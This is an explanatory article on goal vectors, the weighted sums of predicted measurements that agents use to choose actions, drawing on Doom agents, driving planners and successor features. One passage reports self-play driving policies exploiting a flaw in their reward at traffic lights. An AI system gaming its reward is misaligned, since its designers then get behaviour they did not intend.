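# Goal vectors: stating an agent's objective as weights on predicted measurements

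## Objectives, measurements and weights

A goal vector is a list of numbers that states what an artificial agent should pursue. Each number is a weight on one quantity that the agent can measure and predict, such as its own speed or its distance from a pedestrian. To choose an action, the agent predicts these quantities for each available action, multiplies each prediction by its weight, adds up the products and takes the action with the highest total. *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2016) set out the scheme in this form for agents that play the video game Doom. Similar weighted sums are common in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Several research groups now use them to train driving software.

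A self-driving car on a country lane with no pavement comes up behind a pedestrian walking in the same direction. It has to get past without hitting or frightening anyone, and without trailing behind at walking pace for the next kilometre. For human drivers in Britain, The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* covers both parts of the task. Under rule 163, a driver passing a pedestrian in the road should leave at least 2 metres and keep to a low speed, and should wait behind if there isn't that much room. Under rule 169, the driver should not hold up a long queue of traffic. The rules don't put numbers on "low speed" or "long queue", or specify how much delay an extra half-metre of room beyond the minimum is worth.

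Regulators of driverless cars have run into the same difficulty. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft had a clause on "unreasonable disruption" of traffic. That April, Britain proposed rewording the guidance on this clause to make clear that a car may still use an on-ramp, slow for a traffic light or wait to make a turn, even though other drivers then have to adapt their speed (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). A person can apply wording like that, but a program that compares two manoeuvres needs a number for each, so somebody has to decide what the car measures and how much each measurement counts.

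### From a scene to a single number

A *measurement* is a number that the agent can observe now and predict for later. Suppose the car has two measurements, the gap to the pedestrian and the distance it covers along the road, both in metres. Dosovitskiy and Koltun separate measurements from the rest of what an agent senses, such as the camera image. The agent tries to predict its measurements, and the designer can express its goals in terms of them. The camera image matters only because it helps the agent make these predictions. The designer can't put a weight on the pedestrian's alarm unless someone has listed it as a measurement.

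The *predicted outcome* of an action is the set of values the agent expects its measurements to have if it takes that action. Say the car looks ten seconds ahead and has three options. It can pass the pedestrian at 30 km/h with 1 metre to spare, swing out and pass at 20 km/h with 2 metres to spare, or stay 3 metres behind at the pedestrian's 5 km/h. It would cover about 83, 56 or 14 metres respectively in that time.

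Each option that leaves more room makes less progress, so the car cannot choose on these pairs of figures alone. It needs a *utility*, a single number by which it can rank the predicted outcomes. The simplest way to get one is to give every measurement a *weight*, which is the amount by which one more unit of that measurement raises or lowers the total. The weights together form the *goal vector*. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the predictions and g₁, g₂ and so on the weights, then

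u = g₁f₁ + g₂f₂ + … + gₙfₙ

Dosovitskiy and Koltun use the predicted change in each measurement rather than its future value. This doesn't affect the ranking of actions, because the present value is the same whichever action the agent takes. They also predict each measurement at several future moments and give each prediction its own weight.

Let a metre of road count for 1. The car's behaviour then depends entirely on what a metre of gap counts for:

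| Option | Gap | Distance in 10 s | Total, gap weight 10 | Total, gap weight 30 | Total, gap weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 30 km/h | 1 m | 83 m | **93** | 113 | 133 |
| Pass at 20 km/h | 2 m | 56 m | 76 | **116** | 156 |
| Follow at 5 km/h | 3 m | 14 m | 44 | 104 | **164** |

When the gap weight is between 27 and 42, the car does roughly what a considerate driver would do. Below 27 it squeezes past, and above 42 it crawls. "Safe but not too slow" therefore corresponds to a range of about 15 points on one weight, which you couldn't work out from the phrase alone.

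### Scoring steps and scoring predictions

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The routine above (predict, weigh, take the highest total) is one policy. In reinforcement learning the policy is more often a neural network that goes straight from the situation to an action without computing any such totals, and the designer shapes it from outside with a *reward function*. As Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it, a reward function R takes the situation before a step, the action, and the situation after the step, and gives back a number. Adding these numbers over a whole drive gives the return:

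G = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the average return. Knox and colleagues point out that utility theorists call the return a utility, while control engineers flip its sign and call it a cost.

For the car, the reward function might add a point for every metre gained since the last step and subtract points whenever the gap falls below 2 metres. It scores the car after each step during training, usually in a simulator. Once training ends, the car drives by the policy alone. If passengers then complain that it drives too slowly, the designer can increase the weight on progress, but the car usually won't drive any differently until someone retrains the policy.

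The agent applies the goal vector when it chooses an action, weighting the measurements it predicts for each option. If the designer of the crawling car lowers the gap weight from 50 to 30, the same trained network ranks the three options differently at the next pedestrian. Dosovitskiy and Koltun stress that the goal vector used after training need not match any that the agent met during training. They treat the usual reward as a special case of their scheme, in which the reward is itself a measurement and its weights shrink the further ahead the prediction reaches.

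Reward weights can also be adjustable. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner, Koltun and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a driving policy on a reward made of weighted terms. They drew the weights at random for each simulated driver and gave them to the network as an extra input. A single network learned to drive cautiously under some weights and aggressively under others, so users can set its driving style without retraining. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also use random weights in training and one chosen setting afterwards.

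An agent with a goal vector multiplies the weights by explicit predictions, which an engineer can print out and compare with what the car then did. The Apple policy instead takes the weights as another input to its network, so an engineer has to watch it drive to find out how the weights affect the steering.

### Why a weighted sum

Both routes must produce a single number, because an agent has to rank its options to pick the best one. Knox and colleagues describe two steps for driving. The designer first lists everything that matters and expresses each item as a quantity: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer then combines these quantities into a single value. Many formulas could do this, such as multiplying the items or counting only the worst one. Dosovitskiy and Koltun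 allow any formula with adjustable parameters, but they use a weighted sum in all their experiments. A weighted sum is also the usual choice in multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of agents with several scores at once. *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as "highly prevalent", and *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the common setting.

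One reason is a piece of school algebra. Suppose each step t of a drive yields two scores, aₜ for progress and bₜ for comfort, with weights v and w. Then

Σ(v·aₜ + w·bₜ) = v·Σaₜ + w·Σbₜ

Weighting the scores at each step and then adding them up gives the same result as adding up each score over the drive and then weighting the totals. The same holds for averages over many drives. A designer can therefore give the weighted score to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which expects one number per step, and the algorithm will optimize the intended long-run quantity. *gTLO* (2022) lists this compatibility with conventional methods as an advantage of the linear form, and *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise says that fixed weights reduce a problem with many objectives to one that standard methods already solve. A rule that counts only the worse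 of the two scores lacks this property. If a drive has two steps with scores (1, 0) and (0, 1), the worse score is 0 at each step, which adds up to 0, but the totals for the drive are (1, 1), and the worse of those is 1.

The sum also takes little computation when the agent chooses an action, with one multiplication per prediction for each action it considers. Changing the agent's priorities is easy because it only requires changing a number, not the formula. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) represents different users' preferences as different weight vectors, so a hurried commuter and a nervous passenger could share one car with different weights. When nobody knows the right weights in advance, searching over lists of numbers is also much easier than searching over every possible formula.

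Designers can also read the weights. Rowe and colleagues publish the setting that makes their policy a "careful driver", and a newcomer can see that it puts 3.0 on collisions, 1.0 on running a red light and 0 on speeding, which the simulator caps by other means. By contrast, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes an assistant whose user asks to get fitter. A neural network would compute the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and would adapt as the user reported being more or less satisfied. This is more flexible than a fixed list of weights, but the user could not look up how much an hour of sleep counts.

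A weighted sum also avoids wasteful choices, as long as every weight is positive. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a policy as *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. With room and progress as the two objectives, all three options in the table are Pareto-optimal. Passing at 20 km/h with a gap of 1 metre is not, because the car could leave 2 metres at the same speed. The weighted sum never selects the narrower gap, since an outcome that is better on one objective and no worse on the other always has the higher total. This is a weak guarantee, though, because squeezing past the pedestrian and crawling behind are both Pareto-optimal, and the choice between them depends only on the weights.

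### Three questions about any set of weights

When a car with a goal vector drives badly, the cause may be the vector's weights, the training or the road, and each has a different remedy.

*Do the weights match what the designer wants?* A gap weight of 50 does not, because the car crawls even though its calculations are correct. Anca Dragan, who spent a day a week at the driverless-car company Waymo for six years, described how hard it is to get the numbers right (Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*). Her examples include defining passenger comfort and deciding when a car may cross a double line, which is illegal in California but sometimes clearly the right thing to do. Knox and colleagues add that passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians have different interests, and that the proper balance between them may vary by region. They found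 no research on how to measure how well a given formula serves all these groups.

Good weights can still produce a bad manoeuvre if the predictions are wrong, for example if the network predicts a gap of 2 metres and the car then leaves 1.2. Evidence that an agent responds to its weights also doesn't show that it drives well. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on the map of a real city and confirmed that different reward weights gave the intended variety of driving styles. Yet the policies also exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. These faults came from what the reward counted, so even a policy that responded perfectly to its weights would have them.

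Weights chosen for one set of conditions may not suit another. Under Rule 163, drivers should give pedestrians more space in bad weather and at night. On an icy evening, the car in the example would predict the same gaps and distances as on a dry afternoon, because neither measurement accounts for ice. With a gap weight of 30, it would still go past at 20 km/h with a 2-metre gap. Dragan described a related failure, in which something that is good in small amounts gets a high weight because only small amounts occur in training. The weight then keeps rewarding it when much larger amounts become possible. This could happen with a weight on speed if the designer set it in city traffic that never let the car exceed 30 km/h, and the car then drove on an open road.

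## How a goal vector turns predictions into an action

Dosovitskiy and Koltun called their method *direct future prediction*. They tested it on Doom, a first-person shooter in which the player roams a maze, fights monsters and picks up health kits and ammunition. The agent receives the screen image and a few of the game's counters, which serve as its measurements. In the two hardest scenarios, Battle and Battle 2, these are ammunition, health and the number of monsters killed.

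### One decision

The agent chooses an action every 114 milliseconds, and each choice counts as one step. A neural network takes in a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, the current measurements m and the goal vector g. For every available action, the network predicts how much each measurement will change after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. In Battle, the agent can combine eight basic moves, such as turning, running and shooting, into 256 different actions. With three measurements and six time steps for each action, the network makes 4,608 predictions per decision.

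If t is the present step, the changes that follow an action are

f = (mₜ₊₁ − mₜ, mₜ₊₂ − mₜ, mₜ₊₄ − mₜ, …, mₜ₊₃₂ − mₜ)

and their utility is

u(f; g) = gᵀf

where gᵀf is shorthand for the weighted sum. The agent can't know f in advance, so it puts the network's prediction for each action in its place.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun worked through a small example in their ICLR 2017 slides, with one future moment, three measurements and g = (0.5, 0.5, 1). The left half of this table uses their numbers. The right half shows the scores for changes in the measurements instead, assuming the measurements are currently (1, 1, 1).

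| Action | Predicted measurements | Total | Change from (1, 1, 1) | Total of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 1) | 1 + 1 + 1 = **3** | (1, 1, 0) | **1** |
| B | (1, −3, 2) | 0.5 − 1.5 + 2 = 1 | (0, −4, 1) | −1 |
| C | (−2, 0, 0) | −1 + 0 + 0 = −1 | (−3, −1, −1) | −3 |
| D | (0, 0, 2) | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | (−1, −1, 1) | 0 |

The agent takes action A. Actions B and D are both predicted to produce more of the third measurement, which has the largest weight, but the other two measurements give A the highest total. If the agent scored predicted changes in the measurements instead of their predicted values, every total would fall by 2, the weighted sum of the present measurements, and the ranking would stay the same.

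The goal vector g weights the predictions. It is also an input to the network, because the agent's health 32 steps from now depends on 31 further decisions as well as this one. An agent that hunts monsters will probably lose more health after a given first move than one that runs away from them. Each prediction is therefore an average of what tends to happen when the agent takes the action and then keeps pursuing g. *Neural Online Graph Exploration* (2020) applied the method to exploring unknown networks of nodes and used g only to weight the predictions, because also using it as an input didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse. In that task, though, g only set how much weight to give the nearer and more distant future.

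### Weights over time

Three measurements at six moments require 18 weights. Dosovitskiy and Koltun didn't choose them one by one. They gave each measurement a weight and each moment a weight, and multiplied the two. The moments 1, 2 and 4 steps ahead get 0, those 8 and 16 steps ahead get 0.5, and the one 32 steps ahead gets 1. In Battle the weights on ammunition, health and kills are also 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which makes the paper easy to misread. The full goal vector looks like this:

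| Measurement | 1 step | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Health (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Kills (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The software documentation in Intel Labs' *Direct Future Prediction* describes separate measurement and time weights. The program applies the measurement weights to the predictions at each moment, then multiplies each result by its time weight and adds them up. This gives the same total as combining the two sets of weights first.

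Earlier kills add more to the total, even though the largest time weight is on the latest prediction. A kill stays on the counter, so a monster that dies within the first 8 steps appears in all three weighted predictions and adds 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. One that dies between steps 9 and 16 adds 1.5, and one that dies between steps 17 and 32 adds 1. A kill after step 32, which is 3.66 seconds away, adds nothing.

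A car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 30 metres in 3.66 seconds. With this horizon, a pedestrian 50 metres ahead would not affect the country-lane car's choice of action unless one of its measurements already reflected that it was approaching them.

*TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) tested how much a short horizon hurts performance in Doom, using a simplified version of direct future prediction that forecasts a single reward. The agent's scores fell with horizons longer than 32 steps, which the paper attributes to sums of reward becoming more random as they get longer. In a maze with only two health kits, even a human player needed 44 steps on average to get from one kit to the next, yet the simplified agent with a 32-step horizon did about as well as the best agent without a fixed horizon. It did much worse when the episode ended as soon as it picked up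 one kit, so that the only useful learning signal came at the final step. In that test it scored 43.3, against 75.9 for the best alternative.

### Learning to predict

Training starts with an agent that acts at random. At each step the program stores the image, the measurements, the action and the goal vector. It then waits to see how the measurements actually change over the next 32 steps. The network F learns by regression, which means that the program adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared gap between prediction and outcome:

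loss = Σ ‖F(oᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) − fᵢ‖²

Here oᵢ is the image together with the measurements, and the sum runs over a sample of stored steps. Each stored step records the outcome of only one of the 256 actions. Intel Labs sets the targets for the other 255 to the network's current predictions, so that they add no error.

As the network improves, the agent chooses fewer actions at random and more often takes the one with the highest utility. A better player ends up in different situations, which changes what the network has to predict, so the program keeps only the latest 20,000 steps, about 38 minutes of play. The agent learns without examples from human players. Eight copies of it play in parallel, and training runs for about 50 million steps, or about 66 days of game time.

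Many reinforcement learning methods use temporal-difference learning, in which the agent trains partly on its own estimate of what will come later instead of waiting for the whole outcome. Amiranashvili and colleagues found that this works well when the agent's input is simple, such as coordinates on a grid. In three-dimensional scenes, where the network also has to learn to process images, real outcomes made better training targets. They trained the image-processing part of a network by each method, froze it, and retrained the rest. In Battle, the networks whose image-processing part was trained on real outcomes scored 31.8 and 35.2 kills, and the others scored 18.0 and 19.9.

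Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained some agents with one fixed goal vector and others with a new random one for every episode, with each weight between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1. The agents with random goals learned to predict the results of many kinds of behaviour. Only these agents trained on goals other than the standard one, which matters once a user changes the weights.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun also split the last part of the network into two streams to help it distinguish between actions. One stream predicts the average outcome over all actions, and the other predicts how each action departs from that average. The split helps because one action lasts only 114 milliseconds, and the agent's health three seconds later usually depends far more on the situation than on that action. In the example from the slides, the average of the four predictions is (0.25, −0.25, 1.25), and action A departs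 from it by (1.75, 2.25, −0.25). The average adds 1.25 to every action's total, so the choice depends only on the small differences that the second stream learns. Without the split, the agent's score fell from 22.6 kills to 16.5 in a version of Battle with varied wall textures.

### Results in Doom

Dosovitskiy and Koltun compared their agent with DQN and A3C, two standard reinforcement learning methods of the time. DQN had become well known for playing Atari games, and A3C trains many copies of an agent in parallel. In Battle and Battle 2, both learned from a reward that combined ammunition, health and kills. The table also shows two agents from the retest by Amiranashvili and colleagues. Scores are health or kills at the end of an episode, which lasts at most a minute.

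| Scenario | Direct future prediction | A3C | DQN | Single-reward version (2018) | A3C (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (health) | 97.7 | 97.5 | 89.1 | – | – |
| Navigation (health) | 84.1 | 59.3 | 25.4 | 84.4 | 70.8 |
| Battle (kills) | 33.5 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 35.9 | 22.1 |
| Battle 2 (kills) | 16.5 | 6.7 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 11.0 |

In September 2016, a version of the agent also won a competition in mazes that none of the entrants had seen, with over 50% more kills than the runner-up. The organisers' account, *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018), reports that no entry came close to the level of a competent human.

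Part of the sixfold lead over A3C in Battle came from how A3C was set up. When Amiranashvili and colleagues gave A3C the measurements as an input and let it observe 20 steps of real reward instead of 5 before using its own estimate, its score rose from 5.6 kills to 22.1. That leaves direct future prediction about 50% ahead. Reward-based agents trained with *Sample Factory* (2020), a system that can run billions of training steps in hours, have since scored far higher than direct future prediction in both Battle scenarios.

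It is less clear how much the agent gained from having several measurements. Dosovitskiy and Koltun removed parts of the method one at a time, again with varied textures:

| What the network predicts | Kills |
|---|---|
| All three measurements, six moments | 22.6 |
| All three measurements, 32 steps ahead only | 17.2 |
| Kills only, six moments | 10.3 |
| Kills only, 32 steps ahead only | 5.0 |

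They concluded that a stream of several measurements trains an agent better than a single reward does. But the agents that predicted only kills had no training signal about health or ammunition, and an agent that ignores both soon dies or runs out of bullets. The single-reward version from 2018 learned from one number that combined kills, health and ammunition, and it did slightly better than the original in every scenario where both ran. Amiranashvili and colleagues therefore wrote that the method doesn't depend on splitting the reward into measurements. So the agent needs to learn about health and ammunition in some form. Keeping them separate doesn't raise its score, but it does keep the weights adjustable after training.

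### Ordinary reward as a special case

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes a *discounted* return, in which each reward counts a little less than the one before:

G = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

If the only measurement is the reward at each step, a discount factor γ slightly below 1 gives the goal vector (1, γ, γ², …). If the measurement is a running score instead, the weights ((1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ², …) express the same objective. This is because a point gained at step k stays in the score from then on, and the weights from step k onwards add up to γᵏ⁻¹, the weight on the reward at step k in the first vector.

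Direct future prediction replaces this smooth decline with a few steps and a cut-off. With γ = 0.99, the value that Amiranashvili and colleagues used for one of their reward-based agents, a reward 100 steps away still counts 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, while the Doom time weights give it zero weight. But an agent can't make a separate prediction for every step of an endless future, so a method that keeps the smooth decline has to learn the discounted sum directly.

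### Successor features

Five months before direct future prediction appeared, a group at DeepMind had proposed a way of doing this for several measurements at once. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of *features*, which are numbers that describe the step:

r = φᵀw

The features φ correspond to measurements and w to the goal vector. Because w is the same at every step, it can come outside the sum over time. The expected return from taking action a in situation s and then following policy π is therefore

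Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)ᵀw

where ψ, the *successor features*, is the expected discounted total of each feature. When the goal changes, the agent keeps ψ and multiplies it by the new w.

ψ describes what happens under π, a policy that the agent learned for an older goal and that may not suit the new one. Barreto and colleagues therefore store several policies and let the agent compare the predicted outcomes of its actions under all of them. They mention an agent that makes goods whose prices change. As an invented example, suppose it sells two goods. Under the first stored policy, action x leads to sales of (10, 2) and action y to (6, 3). Under the second, x leads to (3, 6) and y to (2, 9). At new prices of 1 and 2, these outcomes are worth 14, 12, 15 and 20, so the agent takes y.

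Barreto and colleagues proved that an agent that chooses this way at every step does at least as well on the new goal as any of its stored policies would. If the value estimates are off by up to ε, the agent may do worse than the best stored policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε when γ is 0.99. Even with exact estimates, the agent may not do as well as possible on the new goal. If none of the stored policies ever does something useful, such as making a third product, the agent has no prediction of where that would lead.

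Direct future prediction has no such theorem. It relies on a single network, trained with many goal vectors, to predict what the agent will do under a new goal vector.

### Weights as an input to the policy

A third line of work trains a policy that takes the weights as an input and chooses actions without using predictions, as in the Apple driving simulator. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual method. During training, the algorithm keeps a separate value estimate for each objective and uses the weights to combine them whenever it updates the policy. After training, the policy takes a situation and a set of weights and outputs a probability for each action.

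Some designs keep the objectives separate for longer. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), a truck's network gives each action one score per objective, and the weights combine these scores just before the truck chooses. A separate filter blocks infeasible and unsafe actions whatever the weights are. The arithmetic resembles gᵀf, but the scores are not predictions of anything the truck could measure.

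### Weighted predictions in recent systems

The successor-feature formula now underlies many *behavioural foundation models*, agents that practise without any reward and later take on goals that users supply. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) counts it among the most popular frameworks for building them. Training draws goal vectors at random (*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2026), much as Dosovitskiy and Koltun did in Doom. But in models such as the one in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), a network learns the features, so they have no names like "health" and nobody can sensibly write their weights by hand. Instead, the user supplies rewards for a sample of situations, and a least-squares fit finds the weights that best reproduce those rewards.

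Another way to specify such a goal is by example. *BeJEPA* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) controls a humanoid robot whose goal vector is a network's summary of a target posture, position and heading. The robot's current state has a summary of the same kind. Since all summaries are vectors of the same length, the weighted sum of the current state is highest when the two summaries are closest. One network predicts the summary after the next action, and a second predicts the discounted summaries after that. A movement can therefore score well even if it first takes the robot further from the target posture, for example when the robot has to step sideways to reach the right spot. When the robot also used its predictions to adjust its actions during movement, its body-position error on a standard set of human motions was 61.7% lower than that of an earlier successor-feature model with access to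 the same position data.

Other recent systems have kept measurements that people can read. An underwater robot keeps gliding after its thrusters stop, so it has to plan for where it will drift. In *AquaWAM* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the robot predicts the results of 128 two-second command sequences. It scores each sequence by adding up penalties for distance from the target velocity, thrust, speed above a limit, and spin, each with its own weight. It carries out the first half-second of the sequence with the lowest total and then plans again. In simulation it completed 72.6% of trials across 20 tasks, against 51.7% for the strongest rival, which imitates expert commands. For grasping, *AquaWAM* uses a different formula that scores where the robot comes to rest. With this formula the robot succeeded in 85.2% of trials, compared with 17.9% for a hand-tuned positioning rule without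 predictions.

Several driving systems work in a similar way. *DiffVLA++* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from 8,192 stock four-second trajectories and uses a network to predict how each would score on a driving benchmark's safety and progress measures. It discards trajectories that leave the road and ranks the rest by a weighted sum, with a weight of 4.0 on avoiding collisions and 0.01 on progress. DrivoR, the planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026), also predicts separate scores, and its developers changed the weights to suit the benchmark. Time to collision and progress each have a weight of 5 on one version of the benchmark, and weights of 14 and 15 respectively on the next. *NTR* (2026) adds up the other scores and multiplies the total by the collision scores, so a trajectory that is almost certain to end in a crash scores low however much progress it makes.

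The safe-but-slow problem was extreme in one of these planners. *Driving on Memory* (2026) adapted DrivoR to drive without cameras, and the weighted scores often picked a trajectory on which the car never set off, because a parked car scores well on collisions, comfort and staying on the road. Setting every weight except the one on progress to zero raised the memory-based version's driving score from 26.6 to 34.7. The same change didn't improve the version with cameras, which kept its original weights. This suggests that the weights were not the only problem. With poorer predictions, the planner presumably couldn't distinguish a safe way forward from a dangerous one, so standing still was the only option that looked safe.

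### What the measurements have to contain

All of these methods require measurements that can express the goal. Dosovitskiy and Koltun stated this as an assumption. *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (2019), which used their method to steer an agent through buildings, calls it the key assumption. In *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, Ellefsen and Torresen (2019) advise choosing the observable quantities most closely tied to success or failure. For a car, they suggest its speed and the distance to the nearest pedestrian.

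The assumption can fail because a measurement is missing, as with the pedestrian's alarm. In Doom, no weights on the three counters will send the agent to a particular room.

It can also fail when the right measurement is there but its value to the designer isn't proportional to its size. Suppose the designer of the car wants up to 2 metres of room for the pedestrian and sees no benefit in more. Gaps of 1, 2 and 3 metres should then be worth 1, 2 and 2. A single weight on the gap can't produce these values. The least-squares fit is a weight of 0.79, which makes the three gaps worth 0.79, 1.57 and 2.36, so the car would still give up progress for a third metre that the designer doesn't care about. The designer can fix this by defining a new measurement, such as the number of centimetres by which the gap falls short of 2 metres. Zhu and colleagues did this for their underwater robot when they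 penalized only the speed above a limit.

Researchers disagree about how serious the restriction is. Barreto and colleagues say their formula for the reward isn't restrictive, because the designer can always include the reward itself as a feature. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) objects that the method gives good estimates only when the reward is a weighted sum of the features, which limits its practical use for arbitrary rewards. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) likewise calls the quality of the features a critical bottleneck. Including the reward as a feature covers any goal the designer has in mind before training, and the Intel Labs software has a setting that does this when the other measurements carry too little information about the goal. But including the reward doesn't help with a goal chosen later, because the network hasn't learned to predict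 the new reward.

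## What a weight says: exchange rates, units and ranges

The weights in a weighted sum work as exchange rates, setting how much of one measurement makes up for a loss in another. Even when an agent has the right measurements, its weights are easy to misread as degrees of importance. For the car, Ellefsen and Torresen propose a very high weight on the distance to the nearest pedestrian and a lower one on speed, to express that it should drive efficiently only if the people around it are safe. But a car that puts ten times as much weight on a pedestrian's clearance as on its own speed can still pass close to the pedestrian if that gains it enough speed.

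### The price of half a metre

Suppose a car on a town street is about to pass a pedestrian. Clearance has a weight of 10 per metre, and speed has a weight of 1 per metre per second. The car can keep its speed and pass at 12 m/s (43 km/h) with 1.0 metre of clearance, or slow to 5 m/s (18 km/h) and pass with 1.5 metres.

Keep speed: 10 × 1.0 + 1 × 12 = 22

Slow down: 10 × 1.5 + 1 × 5 = 20

The car keeps its speed because slowing down would gain half a metre of clearance, worth 5 points, and lose 7 m/s, worth 7 points. The weight of 10 means that a whole metre of clearance makes up for losing 10 m/s, but the car can only gain half a metre here.

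In general, if an action changes two measurements by Δf₁ and Δf₂, the total stays the same when

g₁Δf₁ + g₂Δf₂ = 0

One extra unit of the first measurement therefore makes up for a loss of g₁/g₂ units of the second. This ratio is the exchange rate. Only the ratio affects the choice, so weights of 50 and 5 produce the same behaviour as 10 and 1. The car slows down only if the exchange rate is above 14 m/s per metre, because half a metre must outweigh 7 m/s.

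Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with several objectives choose between options, use the same idea. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that compensates for a loss on another. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states that weights must be proportional to the relative value of unit changes, or the sum won't reflect the trade-offs people are willing to make.

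### Changing the units

An exchange rate depends on the units. If an engineer switches the clearance sensor from metres to centimetres and leaves the weight at 10, the car makes the opposite choice:

| Option | Clearance | Speed | Total in metres | Total in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1.0 m | 12 m/s | **22** | 1,012 |
| Slow down | 1.5 m | 5 m/s | 20 | **1,505** |

One extra centimetre of room now makes up for losing 10 m/s, so the car would give up nearly all its speed to gain it. To keep the old behaviour, the engineer has to divide the weight by 100. Switching speed to km/h without changing its weight makes speed count too much instead, and the faster option's lead grows from 2 points to about 20. The weights are still (10, 1) after either mistake, so the engineer can't find it by reading the weights alone.

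Units also make it hard to compare the weights of two designs. The car on the country lane scored 1 point for each metre of road it covered in ten seconds, so 1 m/s was worth 10 points. It crawled behind the pedestrian once a metre of gap was worth more than 42 points. In the same units, the town car's clearance weight is 100, more than twice that threshold, yet the town car keeps its speed because it would have to slow down more for each extra metre of clearance. On the lane, staying behind the pedestrian gained a full metre for a loss of about 4 m/s.

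### Dividing by a typical spread

Designers often rescale measurements before weighting them, so that large and small numbers become comparable. Dosovitskiy and Koltun divided ammunition, health and kills in Doom by 7.5, 30 and 1, the standard deviations of those measurements when the agent acted at random. The division also affects training, because the network learns from squared errors. Without the division, an error of 30 health points would count 900 times as much as an error of one kill.

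The weights (0.5, 0.5, 1) apply to the rescaled numbers. To find out what they mean in the game, one has to divide each weight by the same figure as its measurement:

| Measurement | Weight | Divided by | Points per unit in the game | Worth as much as one kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.067 | 15 rounds |
| Health | 0.5 | 30 | 0.017 | 60 health points |
| Kills | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 kill |

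The agent will use up to 15 rounds for a kill, or give up more than half of a full health bar, although the goal vector taken at face value would make a kill worth only two rounds. One round is worth four health points, even though ammunition and health have equal weights.

Ellefsen and Torresen, who worked with the same trained network, took the goal vector (0.5, 1, −1) to mean that health matters twice as much as ammunition. That is right per standard deviation, since 30 health points count twice as much as 7.5 rounds, but a single health point counts half as much as a single round.

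Dividing by a spread also makes a weight's meaning depend on the data used to compute that spread. An agent that acts at random rarely kills anything, so its kill count varies little. A trained agent kills over 30 monsters a minute. If the kill count of trained agents had a standard deviation of 10, and a designer used that figure and changed nothing else, a kill would be worth 1.5 rounds instead of 15, although the goal vector would still be (0.5, 0.5, 1).

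The same can happen to the town car. For example, it might have weights of 2 on rescaled clearance and 1 on rescaled speed, with a standard deviation of 4 m/s for speed. If the clearance data come from narrow streets, where the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, a metre of clearance is worth 4 points and 1 m/s of speed is worth 0.25. The exchange rate is 16 m/s per metre, and the car slows down. If the data come from wide streets, where the standard deviation is 1 metre, the exchange rate falls to 8 m/s per metre and the car keeps its speed. A team that recomputes its statistics after collecting new data can therefore change how the car drives without changing the weights.

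### How important is safety?

Suppose a carmaker asks its safety team how important clearance is compared with speed, and the team answers 70 to 30. The programmer needs a weight per metre and a weight per metre per second, and can't work them out without knowing what range the team had in mind. The table shows two possibilities.

| Range of clearance | Range of speed | Points per metre | Points per m/s | Exchange rate | The car |
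|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 m | 0 to 14 m/s | 23.3 | 2.1 | 10.9 m/s per metre | keeps its speed |
| 1.0 to 1.5 m | 5 to 12 m/s | 140 | 4.3 | 32.7 m/s per metre | slows down |

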